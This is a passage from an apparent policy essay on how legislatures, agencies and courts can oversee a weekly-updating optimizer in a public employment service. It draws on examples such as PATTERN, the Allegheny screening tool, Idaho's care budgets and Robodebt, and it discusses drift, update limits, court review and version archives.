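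Past data can show how well a proxy predicts the real outcome, but the relationship may change when the optimizer starts choosing which help to give based on what improves the proxy. The service could instead use the proxy to guide small changes and make large ones only after the six-month answers confirmed them. Its main policy would then change about twice a year, slowly enough for a committee to examine each change.

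### Who adapts to whom

The bandit model also assumes that people do not change their behaviour to influence the software. When they do, the speed of updating affects who has to adapt to whom. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) models a decision-maker who sets a rule and a population that tries to get a good result from it. Most earlier work assumed that the decision-maker leads by announcing the rule and the population follows.

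Zrnic and colleagues found that the side that changes more slowly becomes what game theory calls the leader, the one that chooses first and expects the other to react. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers learn to get past it, so its designers should choose a filter that will still work after the spammers adapt. If the designers retrain it every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the filter will adapt long before the spammers' next change, so the spammers do best to choose emails that will work well after the filter has reacted.

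Some ride-hailing drivers have used this kind of power. They switched off their apps together, waited for the pricing software to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then returned.

Most clients of the employment service pass through once and hardly know one another, so they could not easily do this, but large employers could. If a group of employers stopped hiring the long-term unemployed for two months, those clients' satisfaction would fall, and a weekly optimizer might respond with more generous wage subsidies. If parliament fixed the subsidy for a year, a two-month boycott would gain employers much less. They would still adapt to a fixed rule, for example by delaying a hire until the worker qualified, but parliament could anticipate that when it wrote the rule.

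A role reversal is not always harmful. Zrnic and colleagues found that in one common type of prediction model, both sides preferred the population to lead. Their proofs assume that one side is much faster than the other and that both learn sensibly from experience. The proofs also cover only the interests of those two sides, and leave out others such as the taxpayers who fund a wage subsidy, who might not share the employers' view of it.

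### Review dates, speed limits and emergency routes

A legislature could control the pace of the optimizer by fixing review dates, limiting how far policy can move in a given time, or combining slow reviews with an emergency route. Suppose a recession means that 20% of clients should suddenly get a wage subsidy instead of a course. The middle column of the table shows roughly how many people would get the wrong help before the change took full effect. The last column covers an update that wrongly moves 20% of clients and goes unnoticed for ten weeks.

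| Arrangement | A needed change comes late | A bad update takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly updates without a limit | 500 | 10,000 |
| Weekly updates that move at most 1% of clients a week | 10,000 | 2,750 |
| Review every six months | 13,000 | 26,000, unless reviewers reject it |
| Review every six months, with an emergency route | 6,000 | 10,000, unless reviewers reject it |

The figures assume that outcomes arrive immediately and that each update or review detects the recession. They also assume that the recession starts halfway between two updates or reviews, that the emergency route takes six weeks to bring in a new version, and that officials can use it to restore an earlier version at once.

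The speed limit slows good and bad changes alike. It is most useful when nobody is sure how reliable the software is, and it gives colleges and employers time to adjust. But it does not require anyone to look at what the software is doing, and a limit of 1% a week still allows half of all clients to move within a year. Fixed dates guarantee an occasion for review, and people can plan around them, but if something goes wrong just after a review, there is a long wait until the next one.

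An emergency route shortens that wait only if somebody notices the emergency. If a kind of help that the service no longer uses becomes the best one, the service's usual data will not show the change. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) calculates the trade-off between losses from checking unused options and losses from missing such a change. In a simplified case without random noise, one of two options may at some point become 0.1 better than the other, which is one point on the satisfaction scale. Ignoring constants, a service that accepts a loss of 100 from unnecessary checks can limit its worst loss from a missed improvement to about 200 over a million decisions. If it accepts a loss of only 1, the worst loss rises to about 9,200. With no checks, it is 100,000.

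A loss of 100 corresponds to giving about five clients a week the help that currently looks worse. Real answers are noisy, so the service would need more clients than that. If it assigned 250 clients a week at random, as in the change plan described earlier, it could detect a difference of about 0.35 points between two kinds of help from four weeks of quick answers. With an ordinary 95% threshold, it would also wrongly flag a given pair in about ten of the 208 weeks in a term. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but delay real warnings.

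Someone must also decide what counts as an emergency. Scheuerman warns that leaders have reason to exaggerate crises, and a minister who finds the ordinary reviews inconvenient could declare one emergency after another. Parliament could define an emergency in advance, for example as a fall of a fifth in the number of clients who find work within three months, and have the national statistics office announce when one has occurred. It could also approve a recession version beforehand, because restoring an earlier version will not help if none suits the new conditions. Nature's *Greece used AI to curb COVID* (2021), an editorial about Eva, likewise called for legal, ethical and logistical groundwork for using big data in health emergencies.

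### What regret leaves out

Regret measures consultation only as a delay. It leaves out the value of asking people before a change, explaining the change to them and letting them plan around a stable rule. A legislature could still use regret to estimate how much satisfaction is lost by providing these things. In the stable case, going from unlimited updating to four batches lowers satisfaction by about 0.006 points per client, ignoring constant factors. Many people would probably accept that loss in return for a say in the policy, but they might not accept the loss from yearly reviews during a recession.

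The model also compares the service only with the best option on a fixed list, but a review can add to the list. Suppose clients at the first yearly review propose a new kind of course that raises everyone's satisfaction by 0.1 points. Over the remaining 750,000 decisions, the course would add about 7,500 in the units of the first table, far more than the 600 that unlimited updating saves. The model cannot be used to estimate how often consultation produces such an idea, and it omits the benefit of discovering at a review that the service has been pursuing the wrong objective.

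Finally, regret adds up losses without regard to who bears them. A regret of 100,000 points could mean that a million clients each lose 0.1 points, which few would notice, or that 50,000 clients each lose two points, which is a serious harm. If those 50,000 are mostly people with disabilities or poor literacy, an average over all clients will hardly show their loss. Early clients also bear much of the loss from exploration, while later clients get most of the benefit. When parliament delays a correction, the losses fall on people who happen to register before the next review, and they may have had no part in choosing its date.

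## How small updates add up to a different policy

A committee that reviews the employment service every six months will find 26 updates since its last review. Each update may have been too small to discuss, but together they can amount to a policy that nobody proposed and that parliament would have rejected.

### Drift before software

Political scientists studied this kind of change long before governments used learning software. Jacob Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used "drift" for changes in what a policy does while its formal rules stay the same. The US federal minimum wage, for example, stayed at $7.25 an hour from July 2009. By mid-2024 prices had risen by almost half, so it bought about a third less, although Congress had never voted to cut it. Hacker stressed that drift can be deliberate, because politicians who lack the votes to repeal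 a programme can often block the changes that would keep it effective.

Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued in *Beyond Continuity* (2005) that gradual change can transform an institution as thoroughly as a crisis. Besides drift, they described layering, in which reformers add new parts to an old institution until the new parts dominate, and conversion, in which officials redirect an institution to a new purpose.

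In Hacker's cases, the rules stay the same while the world changes. An optimizer also changes the rules, and only the statute stays the same. Overseers need to know whether a problem comes from outdated rules, which need an update, or from unwanted updates, which may need to be undone.

Suppose parliament approves a version that sends 30% of clients on training courses. Four years later, the service sends 24%. If staff run the approved version on today's clients, they may find that it would have sent 36%, because a recession has left more people with outdated skills. The change in population would have raised the share by 6 points, and the updates cut it by 12:

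total change = (new version − old version, both on today's clients) + (old version on today's clients − old version on the original clients)

The published figure shows a fall of 6 points, only half the effect of the updates. The split can differ if staff instead compare the two versions on the original clients, so a careful report would give both calculations.

### How half a percent a week becomes 2.8-fold

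Suppose a client qualifies for a course after 20 weeks without work, and the optimizer may change that waiting period by at most 0.5% in each weekly update. A first increase of 0.5% adds about 17 hours. If every update raises the wait by the same percentage, it reaches almost 26 weeks after one year and 34 after two. After four years (208 updates), it is 20 × 1.005²⁰⁸, or about 56 weeks, which is 2.8 times the original.

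If each update were equally likely to lengthen or shorten the wait, the changes would mostly cancel out, and after four years the wait would typically be within about 7% of its starting point. A 2.8-fold rise requires a push in the same direction almost every week, which an objective can easily provide. For example, an optimizer guided by early satisfaction scores could keep delaying courses because courses can lower those scores at first.

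Chance variation hides the individual steps. Suppose the share of clients on courses starts at 30% and falls each week by 0.5% of its current value. The first step is 0.15 percentage points, but with 5,000 clients a week the share would vary by about 0.65 points through chance alone, so no one could detect the step by comparing one week with the next. A comparison with the same week a year earlier would show a fall of about 7 points, which would be easy to detect.

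### PATTERN

The First Step Act of December 2018 required the US Attorney General to develop a tool for estimating each federal prisoner's risk of reoffending. The tool, called PATTERN, adds up points for characteristics such as age, criminal record and completed programmes, and sorts people into four risk levels. Prisoners can earn time credits by taking part in programmes. Those at the minimum and low levels can earn credits 50% faster and can generally use the credits to leave prison earlier, unless their offences exclude them. The Act requires the Justice Department to review, validate and publish the system every year.

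People made the few changes to PATTERN, which is not a self-updating optimizer. But officials documented each version and outside consultants measured the effects, so its history shows how updates can affect the people a tool scores.

| Version | In use | Main changes | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | Published July 2019, never used for scoring | 17 measures | Attorney General |
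| 1.2 | From January 2020 | Dropped age at first arrest and voluntary surrender; added time since last misconduct | Attorney General, after consulting an expert committee |
| 1.2-R | Fully in use by June 2021 | Corrected scoring errors but kept the old weights | Bureau of Prisons, on the consultants' advice |
| 1.3 | From May 2022 | New weights and new cut points between risk levels | Attorney General |

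The first annual check found that prisons were using a slightly different tool from the one the Attorney General had approved. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), some published point values were wrong, and the data behind the weights contained errors. For example, the developers had counted taking part in a programme as completing it, and each day of work in a prison factory as a separate work programme. Correcting the data changed 37 of 60 weights.

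The consultants and the Bureau's researchers then ran the old and corrected versions on everyone in federal prison on 28 November 2020. About 11% of men and 10% of women moved to a different risk level. Among 122,891 men, 2,337 moved up across the line between low and medium risk, and 2,793 moved down across it. The change affected the prospects of these 5,130 men, but the lower-risk group grew by only 456, so an overseer who watched only the totals would have seen little change.

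The correction had to wait for approval. The report initially said the Bureau would reassess all 14,170 people whose level had changed. An amended version reduced this to the 1,745 affected by the scoring errors, because the Attorney General had not approved the new weights. The Bureau began using those weights about 16 months later. The delay probably harmed prisoners less than it might have, because the pandemic had stopped many of the programmes through which they earned credits. But it shows that requiring approval for every change also keeps known mistakes in use.

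Hand scoring caused more inconsistency than updates did. Staff originally scored prisoners by hand, and more than 20% had a recorded risk level different from the one a computer simulation gave them, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). That was about twice the share whose level changed under the corrected weights. The Bureau automated the scoring in 2021.

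Version 1.3 combined a statistical repair with a political decision. The consultants re-estimated the weights and chose cut points that kept the share of people at each level about the same. They proposed a maximum score of 32 on the general scale for a man to count as low risk, and the Attorney General raised it to 39. The Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) estimated that this would increase the share of men in the two lower levels from 44.0% to 55.2%. The share would rise from 31.7% to 43.1% for Black men and from 55.7% to 65.2% for white men, so the gap would shrink only from 24 percentage points to 22.

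The new limit also meant accepting more risk. In the earlier validation data, about 23% of men in the lower levels had been rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years. With the new cut points, the estimate was 28%. The Attorney General left the cut points for violent reoffending unchanged as a safeguard. The new limit was a defensible choice about how much risk to accept in return for earlier release, and the department published its reasons. But on a score sheet the choice appears as a limit of 39 where it might have been 32, even though it changed the size of the lower-risk group far more than the repaired weights did.

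PATTERN's results have also changed without an update. The department's estimate that 55.2% of men fell in the lower risk levels came from men released in fiscal years 2016 and 2017. The same version, with the same cut points, put 52.0% of men released in 2019 in those levels, according to figures in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). The later group had longer criminal records. This three-point fall is drift in Hacker's sense, and a log of software changes would not show it.

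During the pandemic, officials also used PATTERN scores to help decide whom to send to home confinement, a use that Cyphert (2020), in *Reprogramming Recidivism*, describes as unexpected. Streeck and Thelen would call this conversion, because the score now affected a different decision even though its weights had not changed.

The yearly reviews have repeatedly reported a problem without solving it. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) found that the general scale still overestimated reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people, and the 2024 report found the same. Overall accuracy held up. In the 2024 report, a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than one who did not about 75% to 78% of the time. The Bureau has begun work on measuring reconviction instead of rearrest,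 which might reduce the racial differences. This would be a more basic change than any so far because it would alter what PATTERN predicts.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has already changed what one of its tools predicts. When someone calls the county's child-welfare hotline, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, software has given the screener a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. Researchers led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein built the tool for the county's Department of Human Services, which held public meetings and commissioned an ethical review before adopting it.

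The first version predicted how likely someone was to report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and how likely the county was to place the child in foster care within two years if it did. A second version replaced it in late 2018. According to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool: Methodology, Version 2* (2019), the department and its researchers dropped the prediction of another report, kept the one about foster care and changed the statistical method. People again made and approved these changes. A family that neighbours were likely to report repeatedly, but whose children were unlikely to enter foster care, could now get a lower score even if its circumstances had not changed.

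The main evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County's Child Welfare Office* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), came too late to inform that change. It found that the tool had modestly improved the choice of cases to investigate and narrowed the gap between Black and white children in how often the county opened a case. But its data ended in 2018, before the new version arrived. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) also studied the first version. It found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points if screeners had relied on the score alone, compared with 9 points under their actual decisions. Neither result necessarily holds for the version that followed. If evaluators needed two years of data on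 each version, a tool that changed every two years would be replaced just as they finished collecting the data, and they could never collect enough on any version of an optimizer that updates weekly.

### Value choices in updates and contracts

When the county changes which outcome its system predicts, it also changes which families it worries about. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that agencies make policy whenever they choose what a system optimizes, which outcome it predicts, what data it learns from, which kind of model it uses and how staff work with it. A system that learns in use keeps making policy after the agency buys it. Their example is rearrest, which is easier to measure than reoffending but also depends on where police patrol, so a tool that predicts it can repeat past discrimination.

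In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several shops serving East African Muslims from accepting food stamps because its fraud-detection system had flagged their sales as suspicious. The system had found large purchases minutes apart and many bills for whole-dollar amounts. A reporter found that women who lacked transport shopped together and bought a lot at once, sometimes a whole goat, and that customers ordered meat by the dollar instead of by the pound. Someone had assumed that honest shoppers everywhere behave alike, and the assumption was easy to miss because it was part of a statistical model.

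Such choices are harder to see when an agency buys the software. Procurement rules are meant to secure a fair price and fair competition, and usually only losing bidders can challenge a contract. Vendors often keep the details secret. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programmes. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how its developers had built it. That disclosure helped critics examine the county's choices closely, and a more secretive agency might have attracted less criticism for a worse tool.

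Mulligan and Bamberger would require public reasons and expert advice for design choices that limit an agency's later discretion or decide between competing values. They also want "contestable" systems that show staff these choices and prompt them to intervene. These measures would work well when an agency replaces its software every few years. When updates are weekly, someone first has to decide which ones involve a choice between competing values, and the people who wrote the software may be the least likely to notice.

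### When an update counts as a new rule

Under US administrative law, federal agencies normally have to give public notice and invite comments before issuing or amending a binding regulation. If an agency has set a threshold of 60% in such a regulation, it generally has to consult the public again before changing it to 55%.

The harder cases involve numbers in a manual or a piece of software. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the Food and Drug Administration had set a level of aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, above which it would act against corn. The agency called the level guidance, but a federal appeals court held that it needed notice and comment because the agency treated it as binding. In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required structurally sound enclosures for animals, and an internal memorandum said that fences around dangerous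 animals had to be eight feet high. Another appeals court ruled that officials had to consult the public because they could not derive that number by interpreting the regulation. A cut point that software applies to every client looks much like the eight-foot requirement.

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to set how many hours of home care disabled people received, and many lost hours. A state judge blocked the algorithm in 2018 because officials had not given the public the notice that state law required.

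The exemption for public benefits is one of several that weaken this protection. Others cover agency management, contracts, interpretations of existing rules and nonbinding statements of policy. Mulligan and Bamberger report that the IRS has described its predictive modelling as internal enforcement policy that needs no public feedback. The Justice Department used notice and comment for the rule it completed in January 2022 on how prisoners earn time credits. Three months later, it used an annual report to announce PATTERN's new cut points, which help determine who can use those credits.

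An agency could also put a method in its regulation and let the results vary. Benefits that rise with inflation work this way, and nobody expects a consultation each time prices go up. A routine refit might not need a consultation either if the regulation described the model and its objective. The comparison is weaker for an optimizer, because its updates are much harder to predict.

These tests usually consider one change at a time. A court could find each of 208 refits too minor to count and never ask whether version 208 is still the policy on which the public commented. Courts already require an agency to consult again on a new regulation if the final text differs too much from the proposal to be its "logical outgrowth". Courts or legislators could apply the same test to the difference between today's version and the one the agency originally explained.

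Stricter rules could lead agencies to disclose less. The Knight Institute's *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?* argues that agencies can benefit under US law from being obscure. A proposal that few people understand attracts fewer comments and lawsuits, while an agency that writes down careful internal procedures gives opponents more to use against it. Lawyers for the employment service might therefore advise it to describe its optimizer as vaguely as possible.

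### Measuring change from the last approved version

Overseers would catch more drift if they compared each version with the last one parliament approved, as well as with its immediate predecessor. In the waiting-period example, the weekly comparison always shows a 0.5% change, while the comparison with the approved version shows 30% after a year. Staff should run both versions on current clients, so that they don't mistake the effect of a recession for the effect of an update. They should also count how many people would get different help. PATTERN's corrected weights changed the size of the lower-risk group by 0.4% of all male prisoners, but moved ten times as many prisoners into or out of it.

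The approved version becomes harder to run as it ages. PATTERN 1.3 takes data on prisoners' education from a different database than earlier versions did, and after several such changes an old version may no longer work on current records. The approved version may also be a poor standard for judging later ones. The Attorney General had approved PATTERN 1.2, but it contained errors, so some of the changes in its successor were improvements.

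Parliament could also limit the total change. If the waiting period could move at most 10% from the approved value, an optimizer raising it by 0.5% a week would have to stop after 19 weeks. Only parliament should be able to reset the approved value. If a minister could reset it every six months, eight increases of 10% would more than double the wait over a four-year term.

A limit on one setting doesn't prevent updates from changing the policy through other settings. For example, even if a pre-authorized change plan fixed the risk threshold for coaching, refitting the model could still change who exceeds it. Limits on results, such as the share of disabled clients who get a course, are harder to evade. These limits should cap how much the current version's results differ from the approved version's for the same clients, because a fixed share could prevent the service from responding when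 its clients' needs change.

Public change logs mainly help people who have the time and skill to use them. PATTERN's point values were public from January 2020, but the consultants hired to check the tool did not find the errors until that autumn. The Knight Institute essay calls this kind of openness "fishbowl transparency" and argues that groups with little money need experts to interpret what is disclosed. A log of 208 small entries could also hide drift by making every week look uneventful. Besides that week's change, each entry should give the total change since parliament's last vote, in terms such as "clients now wait six weeks longer for a course".

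Agencies can also rerun old cases on each new version. PATTERN's reviewers knew which released prisoners had later been rearrested, so they could check which version predicted better as well as count who changed level. The employment service would have less evidence. If a new version would have given a wage subsidy to someone who took a course, the records would show only how the course turned out. The service could estimate the difference from clients it assigned at random, but it would need months of results. Developers who knew which old cases the auditors used could adjust the software to do well on them, so the auditors should draw a new sample each time.

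## Court review of decisions made by a version that no longer exists

In week 60, the employment service turns down a 52-year-old warehouse worker for a training course and gives her a monthly check-in instead. She asks a court to overturn the decision. By the hearing, 18 months later, the service is running version 138. The judge has to decide whether the decision made using version 60 was lawful, but the service may not have kept a copy of that version.

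### What the judge needs

| What the judge needs | What may have happened to it |
|---|---|
| Version 60, including its code, weights, thresholds and objective | The next update overwrote it, or it needs software that the supplier no longer supports |
| The woman's data as they stood that day | Staff have since edited her record or deleted it under a privacy rule |
| The other clients' data from that week | Staff have edited or deleted these too |
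| Any random number that affected the choice | The system never saved it |
| The reasons for the decision | The log contains only predicted scores, and the caseworker has left |

The other clients' data matter because places are limited. If the colleges had 800 places that week and the optimizer ranked her 805th, mistakes in the files of five people above her could be why she was refused. She may also have been one of the 250 clients a week whom the service assigns at random under its change plan, in which case nothing about her circumstances explains the refusal.

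In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas dealt with scores that similarly depended on one another. Houston rated teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved compared with the state average, and treated low ratings as grounds for dismissal. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its code secret even from the school district. The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and the union's expert also failed to reproduce them despite having much more access. The district would not promptly correct a wrong score because that would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which might change other teachers' ratings.

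The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs for drug use. Their urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. The judge held that teachers likewise needed a way to check their scores. An employment service that overwrites version 60 puts its clients in much the same position as the controllers.

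The Houston ruling came before a trial and rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, including that the scores were irrational. It also depended on the teachers' legal right to keep their jobs. The warehouse worker would therefore have a stronger case if the service had stopped a benefit she was already receiving than if it had refused her a course. The district settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

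### Whether replacing the version ends the case

US federal courts can decide only live disputes, so they must dismiss a case as moot when events leave the judge with no effective remedy to give. A claim for money usually survives an update, because a client whose benefit the service wrongly stopped still wants the missing payments. But a claim that seeks only to stop the use of version 60 could be moot by the following Monday if a new version has replaced it by then.

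The D.C. Circuit's *Planned Parenthood of Wisconsin, Inc. v. Azar* (2019) shows how this can happen even with yearly updates. In February 2018 the US health department changed its criteria for scoring family-planning grant applications. Several applicants sued, arguing among other things that the department should have consulted the public first. While their appeal was pending, the department paid out the 2018 grants, issued different criteria for 2019 and amended the regulation the applicants relied on. In November 2019, 21 months after the original change, the appeals court dismissed the case as moot by two votes to one.

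One exception, more than a century old, covers government actions that are too short to litigate fully, if there is a reasonable expectation that the same person will face the same action again. *Center for Science in the Public Interest v. Regan* lists several cases that applied it. A version that lasts a week easily meets the first condition. The second is harder for the warehouse worker to meet, because the worker may never be unemployed again and even then would face a different version.

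Whether a court will rule on a replaced version depends largely on how broadly it describes the action that might happen again. The majority in the grants case asked whether the department was likely to repeat the 2018 criteria under the 2018 regulation, and concluded that it was not. The dissenting judge, Sri Srinivasan, thought the alleged wrong was changing the criteria without consultation, which the department had already done again in 2019. Under the majority's approach, an agency that changes its rules often enough could avoid most rulings on them. Srinivasan's approach suits an optimizer much better, because the weekly changes are the practice in dispute.

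The applicants had also tried to challenge the department's continuing practice of changing criteria this way, but they first raised that challenge in a footnote on appeal, which was too late. A lawyer for the warehouse worker should therefore challenge both version 60 and the method of updating from the beginning.

The U.S. Supreme Court has sometimes let a challenge continue after the disputed rule was replaced. After the Court agreed to hear a challenge to Jacksonville's rule reserving some city contracts for businesses owned by women and minorities, the city replaced the rule with a narrower one. In 1993, the Court held that the case was not moot because the new rule disadvantaged the other contractors "in the same fundamental way". Two justices dissented, arguing that a material change in a law normally makes a case moot. If version 60 penalized people for gaps in their work history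 and version 138 still does so with a smaller weight, the Jacksonville ruling would help the claimant.

Another exception stops a defendant from escaping judgment by ending a practice after being sued. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), a man had sued the U.S. government over his placement on its No Fly List, which bars people from flying. The government removed him from the list in 2016, after he sued, and stated that it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough to end the case, because the government had not shown that it would not do the same thing again.

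An agency would struggle to show this about an optimizer. Officials may not intend to bring back version 60's rule, but the software could arrive at it again next month unless they prevent it. The agency could argue that it replaced the version on schedule, not to escape a lawsuit. If a court accepted that, the claimant would probably have to prove that the problem was likely to recur, as the applicants did in the grants case.

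A class action offers more protection. In *Sosna v. Iowa* (1975), a woman challenged a rule that she had to live in the state for a year before seeking a divorce. The rule no longer barred her from divorcing by the time the Supreme Court heard the case, but the Court decided it because she also represented other people whom the rule still affected. English courts have more freedom, since they can hear a dispute that no longer affects the claimant if there is a good public reason, such as the existence of many similar cases.

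### The reasons for the original decision

Even if the case survives, the service may be tempted to defend the old decision with the new version. Its lawyers could run the woman's data through version 138, find that it also refuses her a course, and argue that the original mistake made no difference.

American federal courts normally reject new reasons of this kind. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the managers of a utility company had bought its shares while it was reorganizing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), relying on principles from earlier court decisions, refused to let them exchange the shares on the same terms as other shareholders. The Supreme Court found that those principles did not support the refusal, and it would not uphold the order on grounds the SEC had not relied on at the time. An agency must therefore defend a decision with the reasons it had when it made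 it.

But the SEC then reconsidered, reached the same result for new reasons, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947. Similarly, the court might set aside version 60's decision about the warehouse worker and order the service to decide again, and the service might lawfully refuse her again using version 138.

European law also focuses on how a decision was made at the time. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case of an Austrian who could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an organization that makes such a decision must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. A useful explanation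 might show how different data would have changed the result.

For example, the service could tell the woman that she would have got a course after 26 weeks without work instead of 22, but it would have to calculate this with version 60. Version 138 might give a different number or not use time out of work, so an explanation based on it would be false even if every figure were calculated correctly.

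The CJEU also held that a company cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible compromise for software from a private supplier, but the ruling also shows how slowly courts work. The Austrian court referred its questions in February 2022, and the CJEU answered them three years later in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The employment service would have gone through about 156 versions in that time.

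### Whom a ruling helps

Suppose the judge finds that version 60 wrongly counted short temporary jobs as a return to work. If the error was present from version 52 to version 91, it could have affected any of the 200,000 people who registered in those 40 weeks. A remedy for everyone assessed under version 60, rather than for the claimant alone, would still cover only 5,000 of them.

To find the others, the service would have to correct the error in all 40 versions and rerun them. If 2% of decisions changed, 4,000 people would have a claim. Some would gain a course and others would lose one, because places were limited. The service could hardly take back a course that someone had finished, so it would have to pay for extra places or compensation.

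American courts are now less able to help people who have not sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably cannot block a government policy for everyone when a narrower order would fully protect the people who sued. The Court left class actions available, and an Idaho case shows how much they can achieve.

In July 2011 Idaho changed the software that set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The state altered the weights, the variables and the starting amount, and many people's budgets fell, according to a case summary by Midpage. The letters they received did not explain why. The ACLU, a civil liberties group on the plaintiffs' side, says the state kept the formula secret until a judge ordered the state to disclose it a few weeks after the lawsuit began.

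In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho let a small group of participants sue on behalf of about 3,600 people and extended to all of them a temporary order that restored budgets to their levels before July 2011. Idaho had objected that those budgets came from a procedure it no longer used. The court gave people the results of the old version while it examined the new one. The state could comply because it still had records of the old budgets. A judge could not restore an optimizer's earlier results in this way if its operator had kept no such records.

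In March 2016, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* that the software itself was unreliable enough to violate the constitutional right to due process. The court found that the state had started with 3,512 people's records but built the software from only 733, because so many were wrong or incomplete. State officials estimated that the budgets were too low for 10% to 15% of participants. Staff used to reconsider the software's figures, and 62% of the budgets they reviewed went up, but the state abolished this step. The court ordered the state to plan improvements and regular testing.

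Idaho's software had the opposite problem from the optimizer's because it hardly changed. The state knew it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so. One manager testified that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing and improving the tool during the lawsuit. The employment service could continue improving its current version during a lawsuit if it kept an exact copy of the disputed one.

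The participants' court victory did not quickly produce a lawful replacement. Idaho agreed to build a new system but missed a June 2022 deadline, partly because it had chosen an assessment whose publisher would not let participants see the manual. The court ruled for the participants, and the publisher stopped working with the state. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the state's health department in contempt in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025). State officials were still holding public sessions on choosing an assessment that September, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). A January 2026 memo, published in the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), describes the department as "back to square one". Fourteen and a half years after the change, participants' main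 protection was still a set of temporary safeguards, including the right to keep an older budget if it was higher.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a bad rule can stay in use after rulings against it, even when the rule never changes. From 2015, the government looked for overpaid benefits by comparing people's benefit records with tax office records of their yearly income. It often divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed that people had earned that amount every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. If they had claimed benefits while out of work, the government could bill them for money they did not owe.

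In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that this averaging could not prove a debt. He made several similar rulings that year. They bound the government only in the cases he decided, and other people could not read them. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions, but it did not, and the scheme continued.

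Court cases did not immediately stop it either. After Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the government recalculated her debt as zero, which removed most of the reason for a ruling. Deanna Amato's debt also shrank, to A$1.48, but the government had already taken her tax refund, so she could still claim interest. In November 2019 the government conceded that her original debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

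Robodebt's formula was simple, and Carney had explained its error 32 months before the government conceded, so nobody needed an archive to find it. But the department had no duty either to apply his reasoning to everyone else or to appeal and get a binding answer. Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024, and the new one must publish rulings with significant implications for government policy. This would help other claimants find a ruling like Carney's, though the department could still decline to apply it to them.

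With an optimizer, an agency would have even more excuses, because it could tell each successful claimant that the ruling concerned an old version. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the agency, within 30 days of losing a case, to check the current version and every other archived version for the same fault and to report how many people were affected.

### Archives and commitments

Keeping the evidence is fairly easy and cheap. Suppose each version takes up 50 megabytes and the record of each decision 10 kilobytes. Six years of weekly versions and about 1.56 million decisions would need roughly 31 gigabytes, enough to fit on a memory card. Privacy is a bigger concern, because the archive would contain years of information about people's health, work and families. The service could encrypt it and let staff open a file only for an appeal, an audit or a court order.

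A copy is useful only if it still works. The service should save the model, its supporting software and any random numbers it used, because small differences in how computers round numbers can move someone across a threshold. Staff could test the archive each month by rerunning a random sample of old decisions. If 1% of decisions no longer came out the same, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

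The claimant may also suspect that the service has altered the version it gives the judge. Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem in *Accountable Algorithms* with cryptographic commitments. Before version 60 makes its first decision, the service runs the version's file and a secret random number through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. At the hearing, the service gives the file and the random number to the judge's expert. The expert repeats the calculation, and the strings will not match if anyone has changed even one weight.

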